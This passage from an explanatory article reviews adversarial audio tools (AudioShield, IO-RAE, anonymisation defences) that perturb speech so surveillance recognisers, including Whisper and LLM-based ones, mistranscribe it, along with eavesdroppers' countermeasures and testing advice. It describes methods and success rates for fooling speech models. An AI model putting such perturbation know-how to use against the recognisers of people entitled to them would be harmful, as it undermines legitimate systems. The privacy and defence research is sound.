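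### AudioShield

Jin, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Whispering Under the Eaves*, take a different approach in their tool, AudioShield. It uses parts of VITS, a speech synthesiser. An encoder *E* converts the speech *x* into a code, which is a set of numbers that describe it. AudioShield adds a perturbation δ to the code, and a decoder *D* turns the result back into sound:

$$x' = D(E(x) + \delta), \qquad \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le 0.5$$

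The condition on the right means that no number in the code changes by more than 0.5. Since the decoder was trained to produce natural speech, the output sounds more like an odd voice than a voice with hiss over it.

The team computed the perturbation δ in advance from 500 short audiobook clips. Software adjusted δ until an open recogniser, DeepSpeech 2, tended to transcribe every clip as "open the door". The software also pulled δ towards the encoding of a synthetic voice saying that phrase, which made δ work better on other recognisers. Those recognisers don't have to produce the phrase, since any wrong text will serve the caller.

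AudioShield was built on one old recogniser but transferred well to others. On 2,000 test clips, it succeeded 91% of the time against Google's recogniser, 81% against Alibaba's, 80% against iFlytek's and 78% against Amazon's, an average of 82%. All four recognisers had word error rates below 5% on the clean clips. Three earlier universal perturbations averaged between 38% and 54%. AudioShield also succeeded 85% of the time against Whisper, and 77% and 80% against two recognisers based on large language models.

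"Success" means a character error rate of at least 50%, a standard that Mathov and colleagues had already criticised. If a caller says "Meet me at the north gate at nine" and the transcript reads "north gate nine", the recogniser has dropped 13 of the 26 letters. AudioShield has succeeded by this standard, even though the eavesdropper has the place and the time. Many of the real transcripts were much worse. For example, iFlytek's recogniser turned "one season, they might do well" into "most of the time". But the success rate does not measure how often an important word survived.

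The 82% needs several other qualifications:

- The test clips lasted one to five seconds. AudioShield did about as well on clips of eight to ten seconds, but nobody in the tests held a conversation.
- If the rate held for a call of 40 sentences, about seven sentences would come through with more than half of their characters right.
- The figure applies to the perturbation built around "open the door". The team built ten, and AudioShield is meant to pick one at random each time. Against iFlytek, the ten averaged 70.6% and ranged from 56% to 82%.
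- The team discarded clips for which a service returned nothing or "NA". For hiding words, an empty transcript is the best possible result, but it also tells an eavesdropper that something is wrong with the audio.

Forty-nine listeners gave the altered clips an average of 2.9 out of 5 for quality, compared with 1.2–1.6 for the three earlier methods. They did not write down what they heard, so the score is weak evidence of whether a friend would understand "nine" the first time.

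In a live test of AudioShield, a loudspeaker played ten clips to a laptop half a metre away. The laptop altered the speech and passed it to a virtual microphone, a program that other software treats as a real one. AudioShield defeated recognition in 35 of 40 attempts across the four services, with a delay of 409 milliseconds. That alone uses up the telephone standard's limit, before any network delay is added. When the altered speech was sent through Zoom to another laptop, it still defeated recognition 80% of the time, and 36 listeners rated it 3.6 out of 5.

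AudioShield's results varied with the setting and the speaker. Against Alibaba's Qwen-Audio, it succeeded 25% of the time for one speaker in a bedroom and 75% of the time for the same speaker outdoors. Neither iPhones nor Android phones normally let an app replace the microphone signal in a call, so a smartphone user would need an external microphone that does the processing, or the phone's maker would have to build it in.

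Jin and colleagues also tried to undo their own protection. Neither smoothing the audio nor reducing it from 16,000 samples per second to 14,000, 12,000 or 10,000 made much difference. They did not test 8,000, the rate of a traditional phone line, which matters most for carrier calls. Running the altered speech through the encoder and decoder again made it unintelligible to both people and software.

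They also tested a detector that transcribes the first part of a clip, transcribes the whole clip, and treats a mismatch as a sign of tampering. When the first part was three-quarters of the clip, the detector scored 0.88, meaning that, given one protected clip and one ordinary clip, it would rank the protected one as more suspicious 88% of the time. They present this as strong resilience because the detector scored the same or slightly higher on clips protected by earlier methods. An agency would find the detector useful for sorting calls.

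The tests do not include a recogniser retrained on protected speech, although retraining is the obvious next step for a serious eavesdropper. The code for AudioShield is public, so an agency could run its own archive of transcribed calls through it to produce as much training material as it wanted.

### Reversible changes to voice messages

The sender of a voice message has more time to alter her speech than a caller does, because the recording is finished before she sends it. *IO-RAE* (Zhu, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to use that time to hide keywords from both people and software, which the recipient can reverse.

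The software first picks out the keywords in the transcript, and a language model suggests plausible replacements. Another program finds each keyword in the audio. The software lowers the volume of the voice at those points and adds a perturbation that steers the recogniser towards the replacement. It then compresses a record of these changes and hides it in the lowest bits of the audio samples, where nobody can hear it. The recipient's software reads the record and reverses the changes.

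The method produced the chosen false words in about 95–97% of recordings when tested on the recogniser it was built on. With five other recognisers, it prevented a correct transcript in 86–100% of recordings. Google's service correctly transcribed none of the 50 altered clips that the team tried, but it transcribed the restored versions correctly. The restored sound reached a quality score of 4.45 out of 4.5.

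Lossy compression weakens the trick. After the team compressed recordings with Opus, a codec that many messaging apps use, the recogniser still almost always missed the true words, but it wrote the chosen false words in only 9–30% of cases. The main tests don't cover whether the recipient can still restore a compressed recording. That seems unlikely, because such codecs discard the tiny details in which the record is hidden. The sender would probably have to attach the message as an uncompressed file, about ten times the size of a normal voice message.

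Hiding only keywords also leaves most of the sentence intact, and the overall word error rate is roughly 10–18%. If the software hides "north gate" and "nine", the eavesdropper can still read that the caller wants to meet her friend, and a topic detector would label the conversation "arranging a meeting".

The team's procedure for restoring the audio uses no secret key, so an eavesdropper who knows the method could apparently restore it too. The sender could encrypt the hidden record, but if she and the recipient can share a key, they can encrypt the entire message instead. The method makes more sense for a recording that everyone must be able to play, such as an interview posted online with a few names obscured.

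### Hiding who is speaking

Voice anonymisation, a different protection, makes a recording sound like someone else but keeps the words. A source who wants to publish a statement without being recognised needs it. It doesn't help a caller hide the place and time of a meeting, because a recogniser can still transcribe anonymised speech quite well. If she calls from her own phone, the number would identify her anyway.

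Researchers test voice anonymisation by having software judge whether two recordings come from the same person. They adjust the software's threshold for a match until it wrongly accepts strangers as often as it wrongly rejects the right person. This equal error rate is 50% if the software is only guessing. *Preemptive defense against re-identification attacks on voice anonymization via adversarial perturbation* (Panariello, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports a rate of 14% for one anonymiser against the strongest available attack, so the protection was weak.

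In that attack, the eavesdropper collects known recordings of each suspect, runs them through the same anonymiser and compares the results with the anonymous recording. The team therefore altered the known recordings in advance so that the anonymiser garbled them. The equal error rate rose to 45%. The defence works only if the speaker controls every recording of her voice that an eavesdropper might have. She can alter clips before posting them on social media, but not calls that a carrier or a prison recorded years ago.

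The same experiment illustrates how unpredictable transfer is. The strongest perturbations were meant to disrupt an anonymiser, but they also raised one speech recogniser's word error rate from 1.85% to 29.6%, while a different recogniser's rate was only 6.6%. The team could not explain the difference.

### What an eavesdropper can do in return

The eavesdropper can clean the audio before transcribing it. This is called purification, and it uses a neural network, often trained on pairs of altered and clean recordings, to remove the perturbation. Panariello and colleagues tried three approaches against their own protection, which was designed to hide a speaker's identity, not the words. Adding random noise and using a general speech purifier each left some of the protection in place. A purifier trained on perturbed speech removed almost all of it, except when the team set no limit on the size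 of the perturbation. An eavesdropper could well use the same kind of purifier against a tool that hides words.

An eavesdropper can also make the recogniser harder to mislead by varying how it rounds the numbers it calculates with. Most recognisers can run with finer or coarser rounding, and the choice hardly matters on ordinary speech, where Whisper's word error rate stayed at about 2% whichever rounding it used. Pizarro, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026), in *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)*, found that a perturbation computed for one kind of rounding often failed under another. When Whisper ran with randomly chosen rounding, 27–52% of the words differed from the false sentence the perturbation was meant to produce. Comparing the transcripts from three kinds of rounding also helped to detect altered audio, with scores from 0.75 to 0.98 on the same scale as before.

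That is a bigger problem for someone trying to plant a particular sentence than for a caller who only wants errors of any kind. Pizarro and colleagues counted departures from the false sentence and did not measure whether the recogniser recovered the true one. They also fitted each perturbation to a single recording, and a universal one may be harder to disrupt. Attackers who knew about the defence and computed a perturbation for all three kinds of rounding at once succeeded every time, and the detector did no better than guessing. When the team combined the rounding method with another detector, attackers needed far louder noise to evade detection, in one case slightly stronger than the speech. Callers don't know which defences they face, so they would have to prepare for the strongest and accept the louder noise.

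Abdullah and colleagues found that retraining a recogniser on altered speech helped only slightly and made it much worse on ordinary speech. A retrained recogniser tested against Neural Voice Camouflage still got half the words wrong. Both results are several years old. The loss of accuracy on ordinary speech would not deter an agency, because it could keep its normal recogniser for most calls and use the retrained one only on calls that seem altered.

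Stored calls give the eavesdropper the greatest advantage, because the caller cannot improve her perturbation after she speaks, while the eavesdropper can run newer speech recognizers on the recording. A tool that defeats every recognizer on sale today therefore protects a call that will be deleted next week much better than one that an agency will keep for ten years.

### How to test a protective tool

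A success rate for clips is the wrong thing to ask a vendor for. The caller wants to know whether a particular word will get through at least once. If she says it *n* times and the recogniser gets it right each time with probability *p*, the chance that it appears in the transcript is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

if the errors are independent. Suppose that a tool is good enough to cut recognition of "north gate" to 20%, and that she says it five times. The chance is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%.

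| Chance of recognising the word each time | Said once | Said five times | Said 20 times |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 20% | 67% | 99% |
| 5% | 5% | 23% | 64% |
| 1% | 1% | 5% | 18% |

To keep the chance of detection at 5% over five mentions, the tool has to make the recogniser miss the word 99% of the time. The errors may not be independent, however. If the recogniser always fails on the word in her accent, for instance, it may miss all five mentions, and the overall chance would be lower than the figure in the table. But an eavesdropper who runs the call through several recognisers gets more attempts, which raises the chance again.

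The published tests cover quite different things:

| Tool | Call or network | Listeners | Recognisers it was not built on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HASP, by Xu and colleagues | None | None | Six |
| Kenansville, by Abdullah and colleagues | 4G call | 61 people wrote down a call | Estimated, not tested directly |
| Repeating pattern, by Mathov and colleagues | Skype, Zoom, Slack, Google Meet | None | None |
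| AudioShield, by Jin and colleagues | Zoom | 49 and 36 people rated the sound | Four commercial services, three downloadable models and three voice assistants |
| IO-RAE, by Zhu and colleagues | None, but compressed files | Software scores only | Five downloadable models and Google |

None of these rows would be enough for someone whose safety depends on the result. An organisation that is considering such a tool could test it this way:

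1. Write down beforehand which words must not get through, such as names, places, times and the subject of the call.
2. Record real conversations of several minutes, with the people who will use the tool and in their own dialects. Both speakers need protection. If the friend answers "North gate at nine, then?" on an ordinary phone, the caller's tool has achieved nothing.
3. Send the calls over the route that the speakers will actually use, and record them at the far end. Phone codecs discard some of the detail that a perturbation may depend on.
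4. Run several current recognisers on the recordings, including one based on a language model, and give it the secret words as a watch list. Search the recognisers' probabilities as well as the transcripts.
5. Repeat the test after cleaning the audio with noise reduction and a purifier, and after reducing it to 8,000 samples per second. If possible, retrain a recogniser on speech that the tool has altered.
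6. Ask people who haven't seen the script to write down what they hear, and measure the delay.
7. Keep the recordings and test them again when better recognisers appear.

A tool that protects every call in a small test may still fail on others. If it protects all *n* calls tested, its true failure rate could be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), at the usual 95% level of confidence. That is 14% for 20 calls and 6% for the 50 clips on which Google's recogniser failed every time.

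### Standing out

A call that machines can't transcribe may attract more attention than an ordinary call. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that recognisers often turn their altered speech into incoherent text, and that different recognisers transcribe it differently, either of which could alert an eavesdropper. The agency then only needs someone to listen to the call, because people can still understand the speech.

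The imaginary country has 100 million calls a day, averaging two and a half minutes. If one call in 10,000 uses such a tool and the agency can pick those calls out, replaying all 10,000 would take about 420 hours, or a full day's work for 52 people. An agency that already transcribes a whole country's calls could easily afford to hire them, and it could identify the tool's users from metadata.

Mathov and colleagues answer that the problem disappears if enough people use the tool. Wide use would help, since the agency would need about 5,200 listeners if one call in 100 used it. Ordinary calls that recognisers handle badly, because of noise or an unfamiliar dialect, would also give protected calls some cover. But the first users would not have a crowd to hide in, and they are likely to be the people with most to lose. If a journalist's source makes the only call to a newspaper that day that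 the recogniser garbles, her call will stand out, and an officer who replays it will understand every word.
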